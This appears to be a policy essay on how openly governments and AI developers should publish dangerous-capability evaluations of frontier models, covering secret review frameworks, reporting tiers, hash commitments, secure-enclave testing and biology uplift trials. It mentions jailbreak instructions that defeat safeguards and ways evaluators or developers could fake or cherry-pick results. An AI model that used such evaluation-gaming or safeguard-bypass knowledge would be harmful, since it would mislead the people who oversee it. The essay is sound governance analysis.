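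Companies take part voluntarily, and the executive order says that it creates no licensing requirement. A private agreement does not usually need the publicity of a law, but this arrangement affects people who never agreed to it, because it determines which "trusted partners" get a new model early and which of their competitors have to wait. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

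Under this argument, the threshold is the hardest part of a test to justify classifying. It works as a rule because it determines which models the government reviews, but the order has officials set it through a classified process. A developer could read the whole framework and still not know whether it covered a new model until officials said so.

### Secrecy can conceal weak work or political pressure

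If two evaluators each announce only that a model has passed, outsiders cannot tell which was careful. Londoño complained that nobody outside the White House process knows who the evaluators are, whether they are competent or whether their assumptions are sound. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, likewise said that the public cannot examine the quality and relevance of the benchmarks.

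Political pressure could lead officials to approve a favoured company's model despite a serious flaw, or to block a model to punish its developer. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology, and so has not earned blind trust.

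Londoño argued that secrecy leaves room for the suspicion that officials change test results for political reasons, though he gave no example of this. Secrecy is a problem for honest evaluators too, because it leaves them no way to show sceptics that their work is good. He also asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model.

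### The reply that publication is permanent

Supporters of closed evaluation reply that openness, unlike secrecy, cannot be reversed. They therefore think whoever wants to publish should bear the burden of proof, even if outsiders have to wait years to check the work.

This reply is strong when applied to a test's contents but much weaker when applied to its rules, because the definition of a "covered model" gives little help to someone who wants to build a weapon. Secrecy can also cause permanent harm. If a developer wrongly concludes from a faulty closed test that a dangerous model is safe, and releases it for download, nobody can retrieve the copies. Chavez noted that if people never start a company because they could not read the rules, that company is also lost for good, though this is a smaller loss than an epidemic.

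The White House's case for secrecy relies partly on information hazards. It argued that parts of the evaluation need to remain secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information, TechRadar reported. According to Mitchell, another defence of the secrecy was that the framework was still evolving. That could be a reason to label the framework a draft, but it is unrelated to information hazards.

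### How much the critics would keep secret

Few of the critics want the government to publish everything. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Others make a similar distinction.

| Critic | What could stay secret | What should be public |
|---|---|---|
| Chilson, quoted by Mitchell | The benchmark | How the programme works |
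| Londoño | Details that could help an attacker | Definitions and evaluation criteria |
| Protect Democracy | Classified benchmarks and thresholds, which its lawsuit does not seek | The framework's text, participants, terms and criteria for access |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies | Portions where confidentiality or national security requires it | Standards, requirements, structure and operational details |

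Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed his own freedom-of-information request for the framework. He told Mitchell that final agency decisions of this kind are ordinary public records. A White House official had reportedly described the framework as unclassified. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that the government later withheld it under several exemptions, including the one for classified material.

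According to Protect Democracy's memorandum, Jake Taylor, the founding director of the NIST testing centre, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the government should establish public, standardised testing tools, and that the value of trusted, independent testing standards outweighs any risk of disclosure.

Most of these critics therefore hold a view close to that of people who would publish the rules and method and keep the contents secret. But accepting a classified benchmark is a larger concession than it may seem. If the classification covers the method as well as the questions, outsiders can learn exactly how the programme works and still be unable to find mistakes in the test or judge its quality. Taylor's public tools would let outsiders do both but would also disclose some of what the other critics are willing to keep secret.

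## The case for publishing methods and restricting test contents

Most of the White House's critics would let officials keep the test questions secret, and supporters of closed evaluation accept that officials can publish whatever is safe. The middle position builds on this overlap with a general principle that evaluators should publish the rules, the method and the headline results, but withhold the test contents and any specific weakness an attacker could exploit.

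The argument is that attackers and the public mostly want different information. An attacker wants the test's answers, while a legislator or an outside scientist wants to know what the test measured, how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's ability, and what score would have been cause for concern. Evaluators can publish the second kind of information without helping attackers, provided that describing the method doesn't reveal the test's contents. Someone trustworthy must also check the contents that are withheld.

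### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The leading AI developers have proposed their own version of this approach through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information from biological tests by who should receive them. Some items may move to a different tier depending on the results.

| Tier | Item | What the Forum recommends |
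|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | State it, without hazardous detail about the threat |
| Public | Scientific domain | Name the field and perhaps the sub-field, such as virology |
| Public | High-level methods | Describe the type of test and what it covered |
| Public | Methods for public benchmarks | Report them in full |
| Public | Participants | Describe their training in biology and experience with the model |
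| Public | Models tested* | Name them, unless this would point attackers to an especially vulnerable one |
| Public | Example tasks* | Publish harmless ones |
| Public | Analysis methodology* | Explain the calculations well enough for critics to assess them |
| Public | Main findings* | Give accuracy, human performance and the general level of risk |
| Public | Public benchmark results | Report them in full |
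| Public | Limitations | Admit small samples, possible biases and doubts about wider relevance |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models* | Share them, but keep the gravest ones mostly private |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Share the detailed design, especially of new techniques |
| Trusted networks | Detailed analysis* | Discuss what results on stand-in tasks imply about real harm |
| Trusted networks | Model enhancements* | Describe the tools or extra training that raised the score |
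| Private | Specific vulnerabilities* | Tell only those who need to act |
| Private | Training data | Withhold the data that made the model better at a biological test |
| Private | Private datasets | Give them only to developers, evaluators and security officials who need them |

Trusted networks can include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. A vulnerability can move out of the private tier once the developer fixes it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

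Under the scheme, the public gets only an outline of the method, while the detailed design of an uplift study stays within trusted networks or with the evaluators alone. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there was no consensus, so the Forum placed these in the middle tier. As a compromise, it suggested that developers might publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as whether the model had tools.

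Some experts also told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a result gives an attacker little to exploit, and outsiders have good reason to check it. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This approach is sensible, but it means that the public learns most about the least dangerous models. Attentive readers could also infer that a model has crossed a threshold if a developer that usually publishes ten pages suddenly publishes one.

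The Forum's members test their own products, and under this scheme they would largely decide whom to trust with the details.

### What STREAM requires

The Forum's tiers set out what developers can safely publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists what a report needs to contain before an outsider can judge it. It has 28 criteria in six groups, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

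A report must first name the capability and the threat model, state whether any score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and include at least one question with a sample answer. It must then describe how the test was built, including the number of questions, the form of the answers, who wrote the answer key and whether anyone checked it. If people marked the answers, the report should say who they were and how often they agreed. If an AI model marked them, the report should name the model and say whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts.

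The elicitation criteria cover the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the evaluators' efforts to get the best performance from the model. A report must also give an average or maximum score, a measure of uncertainty, and either scores under different conditions or a statement that the evaluators didn't test other conditions. It must describe the people who provided the human baseline, their scores, their time limit and their resources, or explain why there was no baseline.

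The last group concerns interpretation. Developers must state their conclusion about the risk, what evidence would have changed it, and how they expect performance to improve over the next few months. They must also say how long their staff had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about them. This information includes no biology, and it could considerably embarrass a developer.

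Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. By this standard, a report must earn a full point on every applicable criterion to give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the evaluation.

STREAM gives developers two ways to handle hazardous details. They can redact parts of the example question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. One sample redaction hides the pathogen and the procedure but keeps the type of laboratory, the approximate length of each hidden passage and the question's difficulty ranking. Developers can also omit a detail without losing marks if they give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that body about what it saw.

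This standard is more open than the Forum's, most clearly on elicitation. For full credit, a report must describe the methods in great detail, including how the evaluators designed their prompts and how much computing time they allowed. Only the sensitive parts may go to the independent body instead.

Developers have often published far less. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had summarised its weapons testing of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, which said it had detected no meaningful uplift. Readers could not tell whether the model had its safeguards on during the test. Bowen and colleagues proposed that developers at least report whether a model crossed each threshold, without giving the score. Where publishing more detail would be hazardous, government institutes would receive the full methods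 and results and write a public summary.

STREAM grades the report rather than the test, so a developer that candidly describes a bad test can get full marks. Readers can then see that the test was bad, unless the fault is in a part they cannot see. The standard covers only benchmarks, with some preliminary advice on uplift studies.

### Fixing a test in advance with a hash

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that redaction demands. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Evaluators can use it to commit themselves to a test that they are not willing to publish:

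1. They put the questions, answers, marking guide and threshold into one file.
2. They add a long random number, called a salt.
3. They compute the hash and publish it, with the date, before they test the model.
4. Later, they show the file and the salt to an inspector, who computes the hash again. If the two strings match, nobody has altered the file since that date.

The salt protects the secret from guessing. If the evaluators commit only to a threshold in whole percentage points, there are just 101 possible values, and without a salt anyone could hash them all and see which one matched. A random 128-bit salt creates far too many combinations to try.

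A matching hash shows that the evaluators did not change the questions or the threshold after seeing the score. It does not show that the test was good or that the evaluators gave the model those questions. Dishonest evaluators could also publish hashes of ten different tests and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result. A public register with one entry for each evaluation would make that harder.

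### Publishing questions with hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) uses hashes to let anyone run a sensitive test without reading the answers. Experts write questions and hash the correct answers, using each question as the salt. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who answer the ones they can and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor sees only the hashed answers, and discards any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes differ. The auditor then publishes the remaining questions with their hashes. A developer can hash its model's answer and check whether it matches the published one.

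Each question must have one short, exact answer, because a tiny difference in wording produces a different hash. Evaluators therefore can't ask for a laboratory plan, the sort of task that would best show how much a model would really help someone.

The main weakness of hashed answers is that someone can guess them. Bricman proposed a deliberately slow hash function that takes an ordinary processor core about a minute per guess. If the answer were the name of one of 10,000 bicycle locks, a single core could try them all in about a week, and a hundred cores could do it in less than two hours. A language model could shorten the search by putting the most likely names first. Slow hashing therefore protects obscure answers far better than answers from a known list.

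The method also leaves the questions visible, which Bricman recognised as an attention hazard. He considered adding harmless decoy questions, but they make the score less informative. If only 10% of the questions are real, a model could score 90% and get every real one wrong. Developers can also lie about their scores, so hashed answers are useful mainly to people who sincerely want to know what their own model can do.

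### Testing a model that the evaluator cannot see

Government institutes and private evaluators face another problem when the model is proprietary. The developer can read any questions they send to its servers, but if it gives them the model instead, they could leak it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a possible solution using a secure enclave, a protected environment inside a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. The computer's chip also uses a secret key to sign statements about the software it is running, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature.

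The procedure works as follows:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special privileges.
2. Both parties ask the chip for a signed hash of the software in the enclave and compare it with the hash of the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluators upload the test, both in encrypted form.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets, but the enclave limits the hidden code to a list of approved operations that cannot send data out.
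5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

In the pilot, the evaluation organisation AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks and other harms, and no model had processed them before. A second test used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute.

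The pilot did not fully implement the design. Google's engineers could not easily run the model with open-source components alone, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, but it accepted the set-up anyway. Google's own services also signed and checked the statement about the software. An enclave's security normally depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not conspiring against the user. Because Google owned both the cloud and the model, the evaluators had to rely partly on the company they were hiding the questions from.

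Experts also differ on how well enclaves resist someone with physical access to the machine. Trask and colleagues wrote that a cloud provider could not recover readable data even by inspecting the memory. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) noted that enclaves are not designed to be secure against a physical attacker, so users must trust the provider to guard the hardware.

An enclave can also produce evidence for the public. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that publishes a signed record linking the test result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Customers can later check that they are using the model the auditors tested, which they could not do with a hash of the questions alone. The prototype cost about 48 times as much per unit of text as ordinary processing on a graphics chip. Newer chips have largely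 removed that cost, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computation below 5%. Legal and code review now cause more of the delay than computation does. The largest models still need many chips working together, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warned that a trusted output from one chip might not give auditors enough information.

If the hardware is sound, an enclave shows that particular code ran a particular test on a particular model, and that neither party saw the other's secrets. The questions may still be poor and the elicitation weak. Secrecy can even make the elicitation worse. The system that Schnabl and colleagues built releases only a single overall score, so evaluators cannot read the answers to find out whether the model failed or merely misunderstood the instructions. (AVERI avoided this problem by decrypting and reading the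 answers itself.)

### Sorting the information from one test

Suppose an institute writes 300 biology questions and announces that a score of 60% will trigger further safeguards. The model answers 183 correctly, or 61%. If the questions are a fair sample of those the institute might have asked, the standard error is

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 300) ≈ 0.028

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, from 55.5% to 66.5%. The model crossed the threshold by three questions, and the interval extends well below it. Readers who have the score, the interval and the threshold can see how close the result is, which they couldn't tell from "threshold crossed" alone.

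Under the middle position, the institute might divide its information like this:

| Information | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| General threat: a novice who wants help with laboratory work | Public |
| Number of questions, form of the answers and how graders marked them | Public |
| Threshold of 60%, and the date when the institute set it | Public |
| Score of 61%, plus or minus 5.5 points | Public |
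| Experts' scores, qualifications and time limit | Public |
| Model version, safeguards and hours spent on elicitation | Public |
| One question with the hazardous terms blacked out | Public |
| Salted hash of the test file | Public |
| Full threat model, including the steps at which novices fail | Shared with vetted experts |
| Exact tools and instructions used in elicitation | Shared with vetted experts |
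| Scores on each topic | Shared with vetted experts |
| Questions, answers, marking guide and salt | Secret, except from an inspector |
| An instruction that defeats the model's safeguards | Secret, except from the developer, until it is fixed |

Topic scores are in the shared group because they can show where a model is most useful to an attacker. An overall score of 61% reveals little, but a score of 95% on one kind of procedure would alert attackers that the model could help them with it.

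The example also shows why somebody has to inspect the secret part. If the marking guide wrongly gave the model credit on four questions, its correct score would be 179 out of 300, or 59.7%, which is below the threshold. The public could not discover this from the published method, however detailed it was. Such errors are a realistic worry. STREAM cites research in which scores on several public biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, which suggested mistakes in the questions or answers. Outsiders could notice this because the benchmarks were public.

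### What the UK institute publishes

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), was based on tests of more than 30 models. The report gives selected results in aggregate, including human experts' scores on the institute's questions (48% in chemistry and 38% in biology), which models had far surpassed.

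The institute identified the laboratory tasks only as Protocol A, B and C. Readers can follow progress on each task without learning which procedures the institute considers worth testing, but they have to trust the institute that the published tasks represent the full set. According to the technology site Hyperight, the models are also unnamed, so a customer could not use the results to choose between them.

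The institute also published a finding on non-experts' plans for recovering a virus, apparently the same finding that CSIS cited. The finding is an idea hazard, but the institute evidently decided that the public should know it.

The finding also shows why readers need some of the method to interpret a headline. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that the model made success almost five times more likely, whereas CSIS reported 4.7 times the odds, which is a different measure. If 20% of people with only the internet succeed, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. The two success rates contain no hazardous biology, and readers could use them to tell which description was right.

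### Microsoft's tiers for hazardous data

A project led by Microsoft went beyond summaries and gave outside scientists a way to obtain the restricted material. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported that AI could redesign proteins of concern so that the software did not reliably detect them. The researchers worked with four DNA companies to develop patches that greatly improved detection.

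Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by the company's chief scientific officer, describes how the group worked confidentially with partners for ten months on tests and fixes. The group delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the patches, as security researchers do with a newly discovered software flaw.

To decide what to publish, the group consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, some of whom wanted full transparency while others urged restraint. The paper is public, but IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, controls access to the data and code, which it sorts into tiers from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Scientists who want access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use to a committee of biosecurity experts and sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement also provides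 for releasing material when the risk falls, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft funded the arrangement by giving IBBIS an endowment.

The material in this system is restricted but unclassified, so no one needs a security clearance and foreign scientists can apply. Microsoft believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes later proposals for a similar approach to biological AI tools themselves.

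The case was favourable in one important way, because the group found a weakness that companies could patch before anyone read about it. That may not be possible for a danger found in a biological evaluation.

Reviewers' caution was also a problem. *DNA synthesis screening*, a presentation by the DNA company Twist Bioscience that covers work with Microsoft, reported that prepublication reviewers disagreed widely about what was hazardous. The most cautious reviewers often had outsized influence, because authors tended to remove information until every reviewer was satisfied. Each reviewer therefore had something close to a veto, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Twist wanted a shared vocabulary to distinguish facts anyone could find with a quick web search from those known only to deep experts.

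### California's rule on redactions

California has written part of the middle position into law. Under SB 53 (2025), in the text archived by AGORA, large developers of the most advanced models must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must do so by the time they release a new model.

Developers may redact what is necessary to protect public safety, national security, their own cybersecurity or their trade secrets, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and explain it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

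The duty to give reasons is useful because it separates claims about bioweapons from claims about trade secrets. But the redaction clause does not require the developer to show the unredacted version to anyone. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The developer therefore makes the first, and perhaps only, judgement about which redactions are necessary.

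### Leaky summaries and convenient redactions

Supporters of closed evaluation object that summaries that look harmless on their own can reveal secrets when combined. In the invented biology test, suppose the institute publishes the score of 61% and later announces that it has removed 20 questions on one procedure, leaving a score of 58.2%. A reader can work out that the model got 163 of the remaining 280 questions right. It had 183 right before, so it must have answered all 20 of the removed questions correctly, which is a topic score the institute never published. Evaluators can reduce this risk by checking each release against everything they have already published, but this takes care and sometimes means publishing less.

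How much detail is safe to publish also depends on the tools readers have. In 2026 the AI Security Institute tested whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If an agent can rebuild a tool from its description, restricting access to the original achieves little. Similarly, an agent could be able to rebuild an elicitation set-up from a partial account of it.

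Supporters of open evaluation, on the other hand, complain that a redacted page looks the same whether it hides a dangerous answer or careless work, and developers and officials have an interest in hiding careless work. STREAM's independent statements help only if the body making them is competent and willing to criticise. If that body is a government institute, the public is again trusting a closed venue. Governments could ask cleared reviewers to inspect the hidden material, and standards bodies could put hazardous details in a restricted companion document, but neither would let the public check the work for itself.

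Both complaints are strongest where the method and the contents overlap, as in a full threat model or a detailed account of elicitation. Publishing these may give an attacker a template. If evaluators withhold them, outsiders can confirm that the institute asked 300 questions and calculated the interval correctly, but have little idea whether a more determined evaluator would have got the same model to score 80%.

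## How much published evaluation methods would help an attacker

Whether evaluators should publish a detailed account of how they drew out a model's capabilities depends on how much that account would help an attacker. A realistic test may well contain dangerous knowledge, as supporters of closed venues argue, but publishing it could still pose little danger, because few readers want to hurt anyone and most of those who do would fail anyway. The danger also differs between biology, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously.

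### Weighing the harm of publication against its benefits

A simple model separates the quantities involved:

expected harm of publishing = N × Δp × L

N is the number of would-be attackers the information reaches, Δp is how much it raises each attacker's chance of success, and L is the loss from a successful attack. Evaluators must weigh this harm against the benefits of publishing, which lets outside readers catch errors and lets people build defences once they know about a danger.

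In this example, whose numbers are imaginary, evaluators are deciding whether to publish the method of a biological test. They expect it to reach 50 people who want to carry out an attack that would kill 100,000. They also expect critics to find flaws in the test, and think fixing these would make a developer less likely to unknowingly release a model that enables such an attack. If the fixes lower the overall chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points, they prevent 100 expected deaths.

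| Added chance of success per attacker | Expected deaths caused | Expected deaths prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 100 | Withhold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 100 | Withhold |
| 1 in 50,000 | 100 | 100 | Either |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 100 | Publish |

In this example, the size of the disaster does not affect the choice, because an attack that killed ten million people would multiply both columns of deaths by a hundred. The severity of a pandemic alone therefore does not settle whether to publish.

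Whether to publish depends on how much publication would raise an attacker's chance of success, which is the factor evaluators know least about. They can roughly guess how many groups want a biological weapon and how many people one might kill, but they have almost no way to tell an added chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million. Even at the higher figure, an experiment with a real weapon, if one were conceivable, would need 10,000 participants to produce one extra success.

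The Meselson Center at RAND, an American research organisation, has designed a procedure for making such decisions without measuring this term. Its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) asks researchers to score the probability and the impact of misuse on a five-point scale. The two scores place the project in one of four groups, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction. High-risk work may continue with limits on what the researchers publish about their methods or data, and in rare cases the organisation stops the project. Researchers answer the questions before, during and at the end of the project, and an independent group reviews their answers.

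The grid makes people explain their judgements, but it doesn't provide the probability, so two careful reviewers who estimate it differently could put the same test in different boxes. The procedure also relies heavily on researchers to report hazards in their own work.

RAND's definition of an information hazard "of concern" is more useful for sorting the parts of an AI evaluation. It covers information that someone could misuse on a large scale with little or no modification. The number of participants in an uplift study doesn't meet that definition, but the correct answer to a question about a hard step in making a weapon might, and so might an elicitation set-up for cyberattacks.

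RAND's historical example is al-Qaeda's anthrax programme. According to RAND, Ayman al-Zawahiri began the programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications, and the group used methods from scientific journals to equip a basic laboratory and start growing the bacteria. The planned attack never happened. The publications seem to have given the group both the motivation and some of the means, but the group did not produce a working weapon, so the case can be cited both for and against secrecy.

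### What uplift studies have measured in biology

Uplift studies come closest to measuring how much a published test would add to an attacker's chance of success. They measure what the model itself adds, so they are only a rough guide. A model that answers a novice's questions for weeks should help the novice more than a description of how evaluators graded that model.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express uplift as a ratio, U, of people's performance with a model to their performance without it. If U is 1, the model adds nothing. The ratio can mislead because the added chance of success is h × (U − 1), where h is the chance without the model. Fivefold uplift is alarming if one novice in a hundred could already succeed, but much less so if only one in ten million could. If nobody could succeed unaided, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues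 would treat as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability.

Written tests have produced the most worrying results. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.) *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on several sets of computer-based problems. Those with models did significantly better and also outperformed experts, despite the models' safeguards. The UK institute's finding about written plans for recovering a virus is consistent with these results.

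Laboratory work has produced different results. The largest trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, is the one CSIS cited as finding no significant difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports its results. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

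Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no protocols and nobody to ask for technical help. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed a core sequence that stood in for making a dangerous virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

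| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. The group with models also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

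So few people finished the core sequence that the main comparison is not very informative. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without. At the completion rates Hong and colleagues observed, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

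That range includes no effect, but it makes a very large effect unlikely. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that an uplift study have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and they suggest a fivefold increase as an example. The Active Site trial lacked the power they recommend, but the top of its range is well below a fivefold increase. The result applies to novices using mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating it as a worst case.

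Eight weeks with unfiltered models gave novices an uncertain gain of about 40%, so a published method describing who took part in a test and how long they had would presumably help them very little. This reasoning does not extend to an answer key. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and an expert-checked key would correct such mistakes.

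Hong and colleagues' paper also publishes a method in biology. It describes the tasks, the criteria for success and the share of participants who completed each step, which a cautious evaluator might have shown only to vetted experts. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and authorised publication. It could do so partly because the tasks used a harmless stand-in. Two of the board's members represented organisations that had funded the trial.

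### Hands-on skill and expert attackers

Biologists have long argued over how much of their work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how gained by watching others and practising. A novice may read in a protocol that cells should look healthy, but not know what healthy cells look like. If the lack of such skills is the main obstacle to making a weapon, publishing text does limited harm.

Some of the trial's results support this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows movements that a written answer can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people in the model group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

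But the same trial gives reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is such a strong barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor because it requires clean technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, which required them to analyse sequences and choose the right materials. Those are largely intellectual problems, and newer models are likely to do better on them. Hong and colleagues noted that specialised biology systems had already reduced such errors.

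Participants in the trial also did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. But they had only eight weeks, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. One of the trial's organisers wrote in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside them.

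Novices may be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the objection that models help experts sooner and that this help matters more. A trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes, ask better follow-up questions, and has many of the practical skills that novices lack. The evidence on experts is much weaker. Hong and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster, but these were not trials of a dangerous capability. The organiser who wrote for GovAI thought that trials with experts would be much harder to run and that researchers should start piloting designs now.

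A skilled attacker may need only one missing detail, which a partly redacted rubric could supply even if it is useless to a novice. However, there are far fewer skilled attackers than novices, and the most capable may be able to work out the detail alone. N is therefore lower for skilled attackers, while Δp may be higher or lower, and no published trial shows which effect is larger.

### The bird flu papers

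The dispute over the 2011 bird flu experiments tested whether a result could be published without its hazardous details. In December 2011 the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the two research teams, and the journals *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. It also asked them to add an explanation of the public health benefits.

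Laboratories that monitored bird flu had a good reason to see what was missing, because they could have compared the mutations in the papers with those in samples from infected birds. American officials therefore wanted to send the full versions to people with a legitimate need for them. They would have had to decide who qualified in many countries, stop recipients from passing the papers on, and comply with export-control and freedom-of-information laws. They found no workable way to do this in the time available.

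In February 2012 a meeting convened by the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, supporting full publication of one paper unanimously and of the other by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared within three months.

The board had other reasons for the reversal besides the lack of a sharing system. The revised papers explained the findings more clearly, and the board judged that they would not immediately enable misuse. Members had also heard more about the value of the data for monitoring. In terms of the model, they had lowered their estimate of the added chance of success and raised their estimate of the benefit. A third of them still disagreed about one of the papers.

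The lesson for AI testing is that a middle option needs an organisation ready to run it. Microsoft and IBBIS had set one up before they published their work on DNA screening, and the bird flu researchers had nothing comparable. The American board has not helped much since. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* cites an argument that officials have rarely consulted the board on difficult experiments, and that it stopped offering technical assistance with them after the 2012 controversy.

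### Software flaws and techniques for finding them

In cybersecurity, the danger of publishing depends heavily on timing. Suppose a model finds a security flaw in a program during a test. If the evaluators publish the flaw at once, attackers can use it against every copy of the program, but if they tell the maker first and wait for a patch before publishing, attackers can use it only against people who have not updated. If half of the remaining users install the patch each month, fewer than 2% will still be exposed after six months.

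A general technique for finding flaws stays useful after individual flaws are patched. An elicitation set-up that helps a model search one program for mistakes may work on thousands of others, including programs not yet written. Delaying publication for six months gives defenders some time, but there is no patch for the technique itself. Defenders can also use it to find and fix their own flaws, so its effect depends on whether they act faster than attackers.

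Evaluators can publish a software flaw found in a cyber test once most users have the patch. For a powerful technique for finding flaws, they may prefer to give defenders early access and publish only a general description. Ordinary details of the method, such as the time limit and the number of target systems, are no more useful to an attacker than they are in biology tests.

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, is a harder case because fixing a weakness can take years. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks its researchers had discovered with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the encryption standard that NIST selected in 2000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither attack affected any system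 then in use. Publishing them therefore let cryptographers study the weaknesses without giving attackers an immediate target.

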